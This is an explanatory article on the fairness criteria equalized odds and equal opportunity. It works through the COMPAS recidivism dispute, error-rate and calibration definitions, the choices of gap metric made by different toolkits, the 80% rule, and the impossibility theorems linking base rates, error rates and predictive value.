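# Equalized odds and equal opportunity: definitions, trade-offs and dependence on the dataset

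## Error rates, base rates and the dispute over the COMPAS score

Equalized odds and equal opportunity are two criteria for judging whether a classifier, a rule that sorts people into two classes, works equally well for different groups. Equalized odds requires that people with the same actual outcome have the same risk of a wrong prediction, whatever their race, sex or other protected attribute. Equal opportunity requires this only for people whose outcome is the favourable one, such as borrowers who would repay a loan. The computer scientists Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro proposed both criteria in October 2016, five months into a public dispute over the COMPAS score's errors.

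COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a classifier that the American company Northpointe sold to courts and prisons to predict which defendants would reoffend. It uses 137 questions, some put to the defendant and some answered from criminal records. None of the questions is about race. COMPAS gives each defendant a score from 1 to 10, which Northpointe labels "low" (1 to 4), "medium" (5 to 7) or "high" (8 to 10). Broward County, Florida, used the scores mainly to help decide whom to release before trial.

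In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the county's COMPAS scores for 2013 and 2014 with later arrests and concluded that the software was biased against Black people. Its article *Machine Bias* reported that COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counted any score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending, and any new arrest within two years as reoffending, except for traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date. Among defendants who were not rearrested, 44.9% of Black defendants had received a medium or high score, against 23.5% of white defendants. The opposite error was more common for white defendants: 47.7% of those who reoffended had received a low score, against 28.0% of Black defendants who reoffended.

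Northpointe answered with a 37-page critique. Northpointe found that among people with a medium or high score, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white ones went on to reoffend, so a judge could rely on such a score to about the same degree for either group. It wrote that the uneven errors were "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" on groups whose scores are distributed differently.

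Both calculations come out of the same eight numbers, which ProPublica published for the 6,150 Black and white defendants with enough follow-up.

| | Low score | Medium or high score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, no new arrest | 990 | 805 | 1,795 |
| Black, new arrest | 532 | 1,369 | 1,901 |
| White, no new arrest | 1,139 | 349 | 1,488 |
| White, new arrest | 461 | 505 | 966 |

ProPublica used the rows of the table. Among defendants who were not arrested again, 44.9% of Black defendants (805 of 1,795) and 23.5% of white defendants (349 of 1,488) had medium or high scores. Northpointe used the column of medium and high scores, where 63% of Black defendants (1,369 of 2,174) and 59% of white defendants (505 of 854) were arrested again. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that "both were right", and the arithmetic is correct in both cases. The results diverge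 because 51% of Black defendants (1,901 of 3,696) were arrested again, compared with 39% of white defendants (966 of 2,454).

Each way of dividing answers a question that someone in the courtroom has. A judge, who sees the score and has to guess the outcome, wants to know how often people with that score reoffend. A defendant who is not going to reoffend wants to know the chance of getting a high-risk score anyway. ProPublica made this point in its reply to the company and quoted the statistician Andrew Gelman, who thought that such a system might be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective but biased from the defendant's. Corbett-Davies et al. (2016) likewise wrote in the *Washington Post* that an ethical question about what fairness means underlay the technical dispute.

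Northpointe also complained that ProPublica had neglected the difference in reoffending between the groups. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* cited a regression, a statistical model that compares people while holding several of their characteristics fixed. After adjustment for criminal history, age, gender and later reoffending, Black defendants were still 45% more likely than white ones to get a medium or high score. This makes it harder to attribute the gap to age or past record alone. But the regression holds later reoffending fixed, and no judge knows that outcome in advance, so it is still a comparison from the defendant's side, and it does not change Northpointe's figures of 63% and 59%.

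### The four-cell table

The layout of the COMPAS counts works for any yes-or-no prediction. If we code both the outcome, also called the label, and the prediction as 1 (positive) or 0 (negative), every person falls into one of four cells. The table below gives the number of people in each cell for two invented groups, A and B, of 1,000 people each. Later sections use the same counts.

| | Predicted positive | Predicted negative |
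|---|---|---|
| **Outcome positive** | True positives: A 400, B 160 | False negatives: A 100, B 40 |
| **Outcome negative** | False positives: A 100, B 160 | True negatives: A 400, B 640 |

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) uses "positive" for people who truly have the property the classifier is meant to detect, whether or not that property is desirable, as in a positive medical test. With COMPAS, the property is reoffending, so a false positive is a person who would not have reoffended but whom the score marks as a risk, and who may lose their freedom because of the mistake. In lending, the property is usually repayment, so a false positive is a borrower who gets the loan and defaults. The person with a grievance is the false negative, who would have repaid but was turned down. Anyone comparing error rates across the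 two fields has to check first which error wrongs the person being classified.

Four rates come out of the table, and they differ mainly in whom they count in the denominator.

| Rate | Calculation | Group A |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (prevalence): share of the group whose outcome is positive | (true positives + false negatives) ÷ everyone | 500 ÷ 1,000 = 50% |
| True positive rate (TPR): share of people with a positive outcome whom the classifier marks positive | true positives ÷ (true positives + false negatives) | 400 ÷ 500 = 80% |
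| False positive rate (FPR): share of people with a negative outcome whom the classifier marks positive | false positives ÷ (false positives + true negatives) | 100 ÷ 500 = 20% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV): share of people marked positive whose outcome is positive | true positives ÷ (true positives + false positives) | 400 ÷ 500 = 80% |

The TPR and the PPV are both 80% in group A only because this group happens to have as many false negatives as false positives. The false negative rate, which ProPublica reported, is one minus the TPR, so it is 20% in group A. In the COMPAS data, the TPR was 72% for Black defendants and 52% for white defendants. ProPublica objected to the gaps in the TPR and FPR, while Northpointe defended COMPAS by citing its PPV.

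In *Machine Bias*, the 44.9% next to the words "Labeled Higher Risk, But Didn't Re-Offend" is the FPR for Black defendants, the share of non-reoffenders who had the label. A reader could mistake it for the share of all Black defendants who had the label and did not reoffend (22%), or for the share of those with the label who did not reoffend (37%). ProPublica confused denominators in its reply to Northpointe, where it described the 1,488 white defendants with no new arrest as the people "categorized as higher risk", although only 854 white defendants had that rating. The denominator matters because changing it reverses the comparison. The FPR is higher for Black defendants, but of the people with a medium or high score, 41% of the white defendants and 37% of the Black defendants did not reoffend.

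The base rate is the least reliable of the four figures in the COMPAS case, for two reasons. The first is that ProPublica made a mistake in building its file, which left reoffenders over-represented. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) puts the two-year reoffending rate for the whole file at 45.1% as published and 36.2% after correction. The correction also changes the PPV, because its denominator includes both reoffenders and non-reoffenders. The false positive rate is calculated only among non-reoffenders and the false negative rate only among reoffenders, so both hardly change. Having too many reoffenders in the file has little effect on the share of them with a low score. The base rates of 51% and 39% are therefore probably too high, but the gap in error rates that ProPublica reported remains.

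The other reason is that the file counts a new arrest as reoffending, but some people commit crimes without being caught and others are arrested for little or nothing. In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) argue that reliable numbers exist only for arrests, not for offending, and they deny that there is evidence of Black people committing crimes at a significantly higher rate. If they are right, part of the gap between 51% and 39% reflects policing. The calculations above are still correct for arrests, but after ten years people still disagree about whether courts should be predicting arrests.

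### Scores, thresholds and calibration

COMPAS gives people scores that rank them by predicted risk. To sort them into two classes, somebody has to choose a threshold, the score above which a person counts as positive. ProPublica set it between 4 and 5 because Northpointe's guide for practitioners describes medium and high scores as the ones that interest supervision agencies. Northpointe objected that such a low threshold inflated the false positive rate.

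Lowering the cut-off tends to raise both the TPR and the FPR, because the additional people marked positive include some who would reoffend and some who would not. But the existence of a gap between the groups does not depend on ProPublica's choice of cut-off. When the reporters counted only scores of 8 to 10 as positive, Black non-reoffenders were three times as likely as white ones to be wrongly marked positive, up from twice as likely at the original cut-off. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova found unequal error rates across the whole range of cut-offs. She also doubted that a cut-off as high as 7 suited the purpose, since the available estimates for such settings put the harm of a missed reoffender at anywhere from 2.6 to more than 15 times that of a false alarm.

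Rates like these depend on both a score and a threshold, while calibration is a property of the score alone. If a score meant as a probability is calibrated, about 30% of the defendants who receive 0.3 will reoffend. Calibration within groups means that this holds in each group separately, so about 30% of Black defendants and about 30% of white defendants with that score will reoffend. Kleinberg and his co-authors explain that if the same score went with different risks in different groups, a judge who knew this would have a reason to treat two people with the same score differently because of their race.

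COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10 and are not probabilities, so the test for them is a little weaker. They pass if people with the same score reoffend equally often in both groups, whatever that frequency is. Chouldechova found that COMPAS approximately passes. *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* recounts that a group of criminologists who set out to rebut ProPublica found the same. However, ProPublica found that Black defendants reoffended somewhat more often than white defendants in every risk category, which would mean that the scores slightly understate the risk of Black defendants relative to white defendants, rather than exaggerate it.

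Calibration compares people who have the same score, so it doesn't limit how many members of each group have high scores. In Broward County, white defendants' scores were concentrated at the low end, while Black defendants' scores were spread about evenly from 1 to 10. A score can therefore be calibrated and still produce the error rates that ProPublica found.

Splitting the same data by sex reverses the pattern seen for race, with similar error rates but different predictive values. Downey, in *Algorithmic Fairness*, calculated an FPR of 32.4% for men and 32.1% for women, and false negative rates of 37.1% and 39.2%. By ProPublica's standard, COMPAS treats the sexes almost identically. Yet the PPV was 63.5% for men and only 51.3% for women, and at every score women were less likely than men to face a new charge. Downey estimates that women receive scores one to two points higher than men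 who present the same risk, and he concludes that COMPAS is unfair to women. As with race, the base rates differ, at 47% for men and 36% for women. Defenders of COMPAS who rely on calibration and critics who rely on error rates can therefore each make their case about race but not about sex.

By the end of 2016, four groups of researchers, working separately and using different methods, had looked for a score that is equally predictive for two groups and also spreads its mistakes equally between them. According to ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say*, all four concluded that no formula can do both when one group is re-arrested more often than the other, unless the formula never makes a mistake.

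## What equalized odds and equal opportunity require

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) defined two criteria that a classifier can pass or fail, equalized odds and equal opportunity, whereas ProPublica had compared COMPAS's error rates without defining such a criterion. Let Y stand for the outcome, Ŷ (read "Y-hat") for the prediction and G for the group. A classifier satisfies equalized odds if Ŷ and G are independent conditional on Y. This means that among people with the same outcome, every group receives each prediction at the same rate. One group may still have a higher rate of positive predictions than another, but only because a larger share of its members have positive outcomes.

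With a yes-or-no outcome and two groups, A and B, the definition comes down to two equations, in which the vertical bar means "given":

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = B)

The first equation requires equal TPRs across the groups, and the second requires equal FPRs. The invented classifier in the four-cell table satisfies both, because each group has a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 20% (in group B, 160 of 200 and 160 of 800). Neither equation depends on the base rates, which differ widely (50% in group A and 20% in group B).

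Equal opportunity keeps only the first equation. Hardt and colleagues think of outcome 1 as the "advantaged" one, such as repaying a loan. The criterion puts no limit on how a lender treats people who would default. If the lender approved 320 of the 800 future defaulters in group B instead of 160, the group's FPR would be 40%, twice that of group A, but the lender would still satisfy equal opportunity. *Common fairness metrics*, part of the user guide to the open-source toolkit Fairlearn, suggests the criterion for cases where an extra false positive is much less likely to do harm than a missed true positive.

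Under equalized odds, accuracy is the same in every group among people with the same outcome. Overall accuracy can still differ between groups, although Hardt and colleagues write that equalized odds makes accuracy equally high in all of them. A classifier with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30% in both groups would be right about 80% of group A and only 74% of group B, because it is less accurate on negative outcomes and group B has more of them.

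### Which outcome is the positive one

Equalized odds applies to both outcomes, so swapping the codes 1 and 0 changes nothing. Equal opportunity applies to only one, and authors disagree about which. In the COMPAS data, the favourable outcome is not being rearrested. Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, code that outcome as 1, in line with the original definition. Equal opportunity then means that non-reoffenders of both races are equally likely to get a low score. In ProPublica's coding, where 1 means reoffending, the same requirement is an equal false positive rate.

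Yeh, Metevier and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Relationship Between Difference and Ratio-Based Fairness Metrics*, use the COMPAS data too, but they treat reoffending as positive and define equal opportunity as an equal false negative rate, so their version protects people who do reoffend. The choice of which outcome to call positive determines which group appears worse off. In ProPublica's counts, Black defendants were less likely than white defendants to be scored correctly among people who did not reoffend, and white defendants were less likely to be scored correctly among people who did. Two analysts can therefore correctly calculate opposite gaps in the "true positive rate" from the same table.

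### Scores, several groups and other outcomes

Equalized odds can also apply to a score, because it is defined by independence. A score R satisfies equalized odds if R and G are independent conditional on Y, which means that people with the same outcome have the same distribution of scores in every group. Applying the same threshold to every group then gives a classifier that satisfies equalized odds, whatever the threshold is.

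The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve is the usual way to picture this. It plots the FPR on the horizontal axis and the TPR on the vertical axis for each threshold. When the threshold is so high that nobody counts as positive, both rates are zero. As the threshold falls, the curve climbs from the bottom left corner to the top right, where everybody counts as positive. A good score produces a curve that bends towards the top left, while random scores produce a straight diagonal.

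Equalized odds requires the groups' ROC curves to coincide and each threshold to fall on the same point of the curve in every group. Suppose everyone in group B scores one point higher than a comparable person in group A. The two curves coincide, but a threshold of 5 in group A gives the same error rates as a threshold of 6 in group B, so a common threshold gives unequal error rates. Hardt and colleagues call such curves "matching" and reserve "identical" for curves that also agree at every threshold.

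The area under the curve (AUC) is an even weaker guide. It is the probability that the score ranks a random person with a positive outcome above a random person with a negative one. Northpointe defended COMPAS partly by arguing that its AUC was about the same for both races. Kallus and Zhou trained their own risk model on COMPAS data and got AUCs of 0.74 for Black defendants and 0.70 for white defendants, which looks like a slight advantage for Black defendants. Across groups, however, the model ranked a Black non-reoffender as safer than a white reoffender only 60% of the time, but ranked a white non-reoffender as safer than a Black reoffender 81% of the time. A within-group AUC cannot show this disparity because it involves only pairs from the same group.

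With more than two groups, the rates must be the same in all of them. With more than two outcomes, among people with the same outcome, the predictions must have the same distribution in every group. If a bank distinguishes loans repaid on time, repaid late and never repaid, each of the three predictions must be equally common among the late payers of every group, and likewise for the other two outcomes. That leaves six rates to equalize instead of two. The definition also covers continuous outcomes such as income, though Hardt and colleagues spend most of their paper on the yes-or-no case.

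### Perfect predictors and constant ones

The main alternative in 2016 was demographic parity, which requires a classifier to mark equal shares of all groups positive, whatever their outcomes. Hardt and colleagues repeat an objection that Cynthia Dwork and others made in 2012: a lender can meet this criterion by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other. Suppose the lender approves 320 people in each of our groups. In group A it picks 320 who will all repay, and in group B it draws 320 names at random, of whom about 64 will repay. The approval rates are equal, but a person who would repay has a 64% chance of a loan in group A and a 32% chance in group B. This can happen unintentionally, just because the lender has little data on group B.

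Their other objection to demographic parity is that it rules out perfect prediction whenever base rates differ. A perfect predictor would mark 500 people positive in group A and 200 in group B. A perfect predictor always satisfies equalized odds, because its TPR is 100% and its FPR is 0% in every group. Hardt and colleagues emphasize this because it means that a developer who works on accuracy is also working towards equalized odds.

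When base rates differ, a classifier can satisfy equalized odds and fail demographic parity, or the reverse. The classifier in the four-cell table satisfies equalized odds but marks 50% of group A and 32% of group B positive. Fairlearn is therefore mistaken in describing equalized odds as stricter than demographic parity, as if it required equal shares of positive predictions as well as equal error rates.

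A classifier can satisfy equalized odds and still be useless. A lender that refuses everyone has a TPR and an FPR of 0% in every group, one that approves everyone has 100% for both, and one that tosses a coin for each applicant has 50%. Equalized odds therefore needs to be combined with some measure of how good the predictions are. Hardt and colleagues assign a loss to each kind of mistake and look for the predictor with the lowest expected loss among those that satisfy equalized odds.

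### Turning a violation into a number

Real classifiers almost never satisfy equalized odds exactly, so people report the size of the violation. Even with two groups there are two gaps, one in the TPR and one in the FPR. Anyone reporting the violation has to choose whether to express each gap as a difference or a ratio, and how to combine the two. The next example uses two more invented classifiers for groups A and B.

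| | TPR in A | TPR in B | FPR in A | FPR in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier 1 | 80% | 70% | 20% | 20% |
| Classifier 2 | 80% | 72% | 4% | 12% |

Which of them comes closer to equalized odds depends on the formula.

| Measure | Classifier 1 | Classifier 2 | Closer to equalized odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger of the two gaps | 10 points | 8 points | Classifier 2 |
| Mean of the two gaps, ignoring sign | 5 points | 8 points | Classifier 1 |
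| Mean of the two gaps, B minus A, keeping the sign | −5 points | 0 points | Classifier 2 |
| Smaller of the two ratios (lower rate ÷ higher rate) | 0.88 | 0.33 | Classifier 1 |

The third row is the most worrying. Classifier 2 finds a smaller share of the actual positives and raises more false alarms in group B than in group A, yet the measure is zero because the differences of −8 and +8 cancel out.

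All four measures are in use. Fairlearn returns the larger gap by default and offers the mean of the absolute gaps as an option. Its ratio version returns the smaller of the two ratios. AIF360, IBM's toolkit, has separate functions for the larger gap, the mean of the absolute gaps, and the signed mean, in which opposite gaps can cancel. It calls the last of these "average odds difference". Fairlearn's developers noticed the cancelling while discussing a similar function of their own in *ENH added agg argument to equalized odds difference and ratio*. One of them was surprised, since the point of looking at the two rates separately is to stop one from making up for the other. Another said he would generally advise people to report the two error rates separately, which seems the best advice in the thread.

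Measures with the same name can have different formulas. Fidelity's *About Algorithmic Fairness*, which documents the investment company's Jurity library, also defines an "average odds", but reverses the order of the groups in the TPR term. In the COMPAS counts, the FPR is 21 points higher for Black defendants and the TPR is 20 points higher. AIF360's formula averages these to a gap of about 21 points, while Fidelity's subtracts one from the other and gives less than 1 point. The disparity ProPublica found nearly disappears under Fidelity's formula, because the result changes when a classifier is less accurate for one group but barely changes when it marks one group positive more readily, whatever the true outcome.

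Whether to subtract or divide matters most when the rates are low. Yeh and colleagues give the example of a false positive rate of 2% for Black people and 1% for white people. The difference is a single percentage point, but Black people are twice as likely to suffer the error. The two measures have a simple relation. If the rates are M₀ and M₁, then

1 − (lower rate ÷ higher rate) = |M₁ − M₀| ÷ higher rate

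The right-hand side is never smaller than the plain difference, because the higher rate is at most 1. A classifier that does well on the ratio therefore does well on the difference, but the reverse is not always true. Yeh and colleagues recommend the ratio unless the application gives a reason to prefer the difference. They also asked five teams that had trained models with one of these measures why they chose it. All five said they had used the difference because earlier papers did.

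Their argument for the ratio has a weakness, though, because the ratio depends on whether it counts mistakes or correct decisions. False positive rates of 2% and 1% are equivalent to true negative rates of 98% and 99%. The difference is one percentage point either way, but the ratio is 0.50 for the false positive rates and 0.99 for the true negative rates. Anyone who reports a ratio has to say which rates it compares.

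With more than two groups, one must also choose how to compare their rates. Fairlearn subtracts the smallest rate from the largest. AIF360 has the user name a privileged and an unprivileged side and compares only those. Oracle's AutoMLx library compares subgroups with the rest of the population and by default averages the results. Suppose four groups have equally many positive outcomes, and three have a TPR of 80% while the fourth has 60%. The largest rate minus the smallest is 20 points. Comparing each group with everyone else and averaging the gaps gives 10 points, because the three groups at 80% have smaller gaps, which lower the average.

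The toolkits do not appear to be converging on one convention. In the R package yardstick, *fair equalized odds* (documentation built in April 2026) uses the maximum difference, while TorchMetrics' *Group Fairness* reports equal opportunity as a ratio.

### The 80% rule

Many toolkits take their limit on how large a violation may be from American employment law. Under federal guidelines of 1978, enforcement agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of disparate impact, a legal term for discrimination that need not be intentional. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, found that six of the seven toolkits they examined suggest an 80% threshold. Unlike the others, Aequitas also applies it to error rates, so a classifier passes the audit if one group's FPR is between 0.8 and 1.25 times that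 of the reference group. Camp (2025), in *Algorithmic fairness with monotone likelihood ratios*, notes that some popular toolkits still label a model fair within this band.

*The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins and Chen, 2024), a later version of the same paper, traces the rule to California in 1972. No official document justifies the 80% figure. According to an anecdote from the meeting that produced it, the drafters split the difference between those who wanted 70% and those who wanted 90%. They also wanted a simple rule, because the staff who would enforce it could not be expected to run statistical tests. The federal agencies wrote that the rule was "not intended as a legal definition" but as a practical way to keep their attention on serious discrepancies. Courts give more weight to tests of statistical significance, and one federal court has held that meeting the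 80% rule is not a sufficient defence.

The rule was a rough filter for deciding which employers to investigate, and it concerned how many people an employer selects, not how often a classifier errs. It can give contradictory results when applied to error rates. Suppose a lender approves 80% of the people who would repay in one group and 64% in another. The ratio of the TPRs is 0.8, which is within the band. But the lender wrongly refuses 20% of good borrowers in the first group and 36% in the second, and the ratio of those rates is 1.8, which is far outside the band.

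Fairlearn suggests no threshold. According to Fairlearn, the rule has no validity outside its own area of employment law. Watkins and colleagues describe a data scientist who found no threshold in Fairlearn, looked in AIF360 instead and used 80% anyway. Holistic AI's *Binary Classification* counts TPR differences of up to 10 percentage points in either direction as "fair". Classifiers 1 and 2 would both pass by that standard, one of them narrowly.

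The rule may soon be dropped from employment regulation, where it originated. According to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has sent the White House a proposal to rescind decades-old guidelines on unintentional discrimination in hiring. If these are the 1978 guidelines, rescinding them would leave the toolkits using a threshold that employment regulators have abandoned.

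### Two scenarios with the same data

Equalized odds and equal opportunity depend only on the joint distribution of prediction, outcome and group, meaning how often each combination occurs. Such criteria are observational, or "oblivious" in Hardt and colleagues' wording. Outsiders can therefore check them. ProPublica could not see how COMPAS worked, but the eight counts were enough to compute every rate in the dispute, ignoring sampling error as Hardt and colleagues do. The drawback is that very different situations can produce the same counts. Hardt and colleagues prove this with a pair of scenarios, which are easiest to follow using a lender as the example.

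In Scenario I, the two groups repay at different rates, and the lender knows X₁ and X₂ for each applicant. X₁ is a marker of group, such as the language the family speaks at home. X₂ is the applicant's financial record, which is related to group only through repayment. The score R̃ = X₂ uses the record alone and satisfies equalized odds. The lender can predict repayment better by adding the marker, which gives the score R* = X₁ + X₂. But two applicants with the same record then get different scores if their families speak different languages at home, which looks like profiling.

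In Scenario II the lender knows the applicant's wealth, X₃. One group is richer than the other, and the chance of repayment depends on wealth alone. The best score is R* = X₃. It violates equalized odds, even though it treats equally wealthy people alike and does not seem discriminatory. To comply, the lender has to lower the richer group's scores and raise the poorer group's, giving R̃ = X₃ − G, which treats equally wealthy people differently because of their group.

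Hardt and colleagues then choose numbers that make the two scenarios indistinguishable. The groups are equally large, and G and Y take the values 1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0. In Scenario I, the formula P(Y = y | G = g) = 1/(1 + e^(−2gy)) gives repayment rates of 88% in group 1 and 12% in group −1. The marker X₁ equals G, and the record X₂ equals Y plus noise from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The score R* is therefore G + Y + noise.

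In Scenario II, wealth has the same distribution within each group as G + Y + noise. For group 1, this is a mixture of two bell curves, one centred on 2 with weight 88% and one centred on 0 with weight 12%. For group −1, the centres are 0 and −2, with weights 12% and 88%. A person with wealth x repays with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2x)).

R* also has the same relation to repayment in Scenario I as in Scenario II. By Bayes' rule, the probability of outcome y for someone in group g with record x₂ is proportional to e^(gy), which comes from the group's repayment rate, times e^(x₂y), which comes from the bell curve around y. The product is e^(y(g + x₂)), which depends on group and record only through their sum, R*. Scaling the two outcomes' probabilities to add up to 1 gives a repayment probability of 1/(1 + e^(−2R*)), the same formula as in Scenario II. So within each group, R* has the same distribution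 and the same relation to repayment in both scenarios. Since R̃ is R* − G in both, the joint distribution of outcome, group and both scores is identical.

Suppose a lender approves everyone with R* above 0. Among people who would repay, the lender approves 98% of group 1 and 50% of group −1. Among people who would default, it approves 50% of group 1 and 2% of group −1. These figures are the same whether the lender profiles applicants by language or looks only at their wealth, so it violates equalized odds in both cases. It satisfies a criterion in the spirit of calibration in both cases, since people with the same R* repay equally often in either group. No other observational criterion can distinguish the two cases, because the data are the same in both.

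More columns of data would not settle the matter either, because a dataset could contain all three features, with X₃ equal to X₁ + X₂ in every row, and still be consistent with both scenarios. Telling them apart requires knowledge about the world, such as whether X₃ is in fact wealth and whether wealth determines who repays. The example is artificial, with unusually large differences between the groups and a distribution of wealth built to match. It proves that observational tests cannot always distinguish profiling from a legitimate use of information, but it does not show how often real cases are this ambiguous. Hardt and colleagues accept that this limitation applies to their own criteria. They recommend treating a gap as a reason for people who know the field to investigate, rather than as proof that a classifier is unfair, and they do not regard passing as proof that it is fair.

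## Why equal error rates conflict with calibration

The invented classifier in the four-cell table satisfies equalized odds, with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 20% in both groups, but its positive predictions are less reliable in group B. The PPV is 80% in group A and 50% in group B, where only 160 of the 320 people marked positive have a positive outcome. A lender using this classifier would approve 80% of good borrowers in each group, but half of its customers in group B would default, compared with a fifth in group A.

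The difference comes from the base rates. The classifier approves one in five future defaulters in each group, but group B has four defaulters for every good borrower, while group A has one.

### An identity linking the four rates

Chouldechova expressed this relation as an equation. In a group of N people with base rate p, there are N × p × TPR true positives and N × (1 − p) × FPR false positives. The ratio of false to true positives is also (1 − PPV)/PPV, by the definition of PPV. Setting the two ratios equal and solving for the FPR gives

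FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

For group A this is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2, and for group B it is 0.25 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.2.

Suppose the lender also wants a PPV of 80% in group B while keeping the TPR at 80%. The identity then gives an FPR of 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05, so the lender can approve only 40 of the 800 future defaulters in group B, while it approves 100 of the 500 in group A. The lender cannot keep the FPR at 20% and let the TPR change instead, because with 160 false positives, a PPV of 80% would require 640 true positives, and group B has only 200 people who would repay. The lender could lower group A's PPV to 50%, but at the same TPR this would mean approving 80% of group A's defaulters.

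The identity is a form of Bayes' rule, which is easier to see when it is written with odds:

PPV/(1 − PPV) = p/(1 − p) × TPR/FPR

A positive prediction from our classifier multiplies the odds of a positive outcome by four in either group. In group A the odds go from 1:1 to 4:1, and in group B from 1:4 to 1:1. Equalized odds makes a prediction equally strong evidence in both groups, but the resulting odds still differ if the starting odds do. With the base rates in the COMPAS data, equal PPVs and equal TPRs would require the FPR for Black defendants to be 1.6 times that for white defendants.

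Chouldechova concludes that a classifier with equal PPVs cannot have equal error rates when base rates differ. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) describes an exception. A lender that never approves a future defaulter has an FPR of 0% and a PPV of 100% in both groups, and it can still refuse half of the good borrowers in each. A refusal would then mean something different in each group, because 33% of those refused in group A would have repaid, but only 11% in group B.

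### The proof for scores

Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar theorem about three conditions on scores. The score must be calibrated within groups, people with positive outcomes must have the same average score in both groups, and so must people with negative outcomes. The conditions on averages are weaker than equalized odds, which requires the whole distribution of scores to match between groups for each outcome. So if the averages cannot match, equalized odds cannot hold either.

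The proof takes only a few lines. Among the people in a group who have a calibrated score of 0.3, 30% have a positive outcome, so their scores add up to the number of positives among them. The same is true at every other score. The scores of the whole group therefore add up to its number of positives, and the average score equals the base rate p. Now let x be the average score of the group's positives and y the average score of its negatives. The group's average is also p·x + (1 − p)·y, so

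p·x + (1 − p)·y = p

This is the equation of a line. For group A it simplifies to x + y = 1, and for group B to x + 4y = 1. If the averages match across the groups, the same x and y must satisfy both equations. Subtracting the first from the second gives 3y = 0, so y is 0 and x is 1. Any two different base rates give the same result, because the equation can be rewritten as y = p/(1 − p) × (1 − x). Every such line passes through the point where x is 1 and y is 0, and lines with different base rates have different slopes, so they meet only there. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, these averages mean that the score predicts perfectly, with every positive scoring exactly 1 and every negative exactly 0.

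The three conditions can therefore hold together in only two cases, perfect prediction and equal base rates. With equal base rates, the two lines coincide. Giving everyone the base rate as their score then meets all three conditions, but it does not help anyone make a decision. Other calibrated scores can still fail the conditions when base rates are equal. If both groups have a base rate of 50%, a calibrated score might average 0.9 for positives and 0.1 for negatives in one group, but 0.6 and 0.4 in the other, where the data are poorer.

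The theorem holds however the scores are produced, whether by human judges or algorithms, and even if the rule uses a person's group or assigns scores partly at random. Loosening calibration does not help much, because the proof needs only each group's average score to equal its base rate. A score that is badly calibrated at individual values but right on average therefore faces the same conflict. Matsui Smola and Smola cite a 2024 result by Stewart and others that the conflict remains even when the averages differ from the base rates, as long as they differ by the same amount in both groups.

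The conflict had precedents before 2016. According to Matsui Smola and Smola, researchers studying educational and employment tests proposed several definitions of fairness in the 1960s and 1970s and showed that they could not all hold at once.

### When the gaps only have to be small

In practice, rates don't need to match exactly, so Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version of their theorem. If all three conditions hold to within a small tolerance, then either the base rates are nearly equal or the prediction is nearly perfect. The smaller the tolerance, the closer the base rates must be to equal or the prediction to perfect.

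A formula from Matsui Smola and Smola shows how large the conflict is. For a calibrated score, it follows from subtracting group B's line from group A's:

(p_A − p_B) × (1 − x_A + y_A) = p_B × (x_A − x_B) + (1 − p_B) × (y_A − y_B)

The right-hand side is a weighted average of the gap between the groups among positives and the gap among negatives. On the left, 1 − x_A + y_A measures how imprecise the score is in group A. It is 0 for a perfect score and 1 for a score that is no higher for positives than for negatives. The average gap therefore equals the difference in base rates multiplied by the imprecision of the score.

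Our two groups have base rates 30 points apart. If neither gap may exceed 5 points, the imprecision can be at most 5/30, or one sixth. Positives in group A would then have to score, on average, at least 83 points higher than negatives, which is a very demanding standard for predictions about people.

In the COMPAS data the base rates are only 12 points apart, but the predictions are much less precise. We can turn the risk labels into a calibrated score by giving each defendant the re-arrest rate for their race and label. Black defendants then score 63% or 35%, depending on their label, and white defendants score 59% or 29%. The imprecision for Black defendants is 92%, so the gap between Black and white defendants' average scores, when outcomes are the same, has to average 11 points over the two outcomes. The gap is 10 points among people who were rearrested and 12 points among those who were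 not.

Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) are more optimistic in *The Possibility of Fairness*. They studied when a yes-or-no classifier can have nearly the same FPR, false negative rate and PPV across groups. When they allowed each rate to differ by up to 5 percentage points between groups, they found many workable combinations of rates for base rates up to 10 points apart, and in some cases up to 20.

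There were more combinations when the base rates were close to 50%. For example, base rates of 40% and 50% allowed more combinations than 10% and 20% did. Chouldechova's identity explains this because it depends on the odds rather than the base rates themselves, and the odds differ by a factor of 1.5 in the first pair and 2.25 in the second.

Bell and colleagues then tested five real datasets, which covered school results, loans, diabetes and a US population survey. For each of 32 combinations of an outcome and a protected attribute, a solver searched for a set of people to select so that all three rates were close across groups while the PPV stayed at 70%. It found a solution for at least one selection size in 29 of the 32 combinations. One of the three for which it found no solution was a Ukrainian school exam in German, where the base rates were 27% for rural pupils and 9% for urban ones.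 One success was a task on New Yorkers' travel times, where the base rates of the four racial groups ranged from 49% to 69% and a solution existed for selections of 5% to 55% of the dataset.

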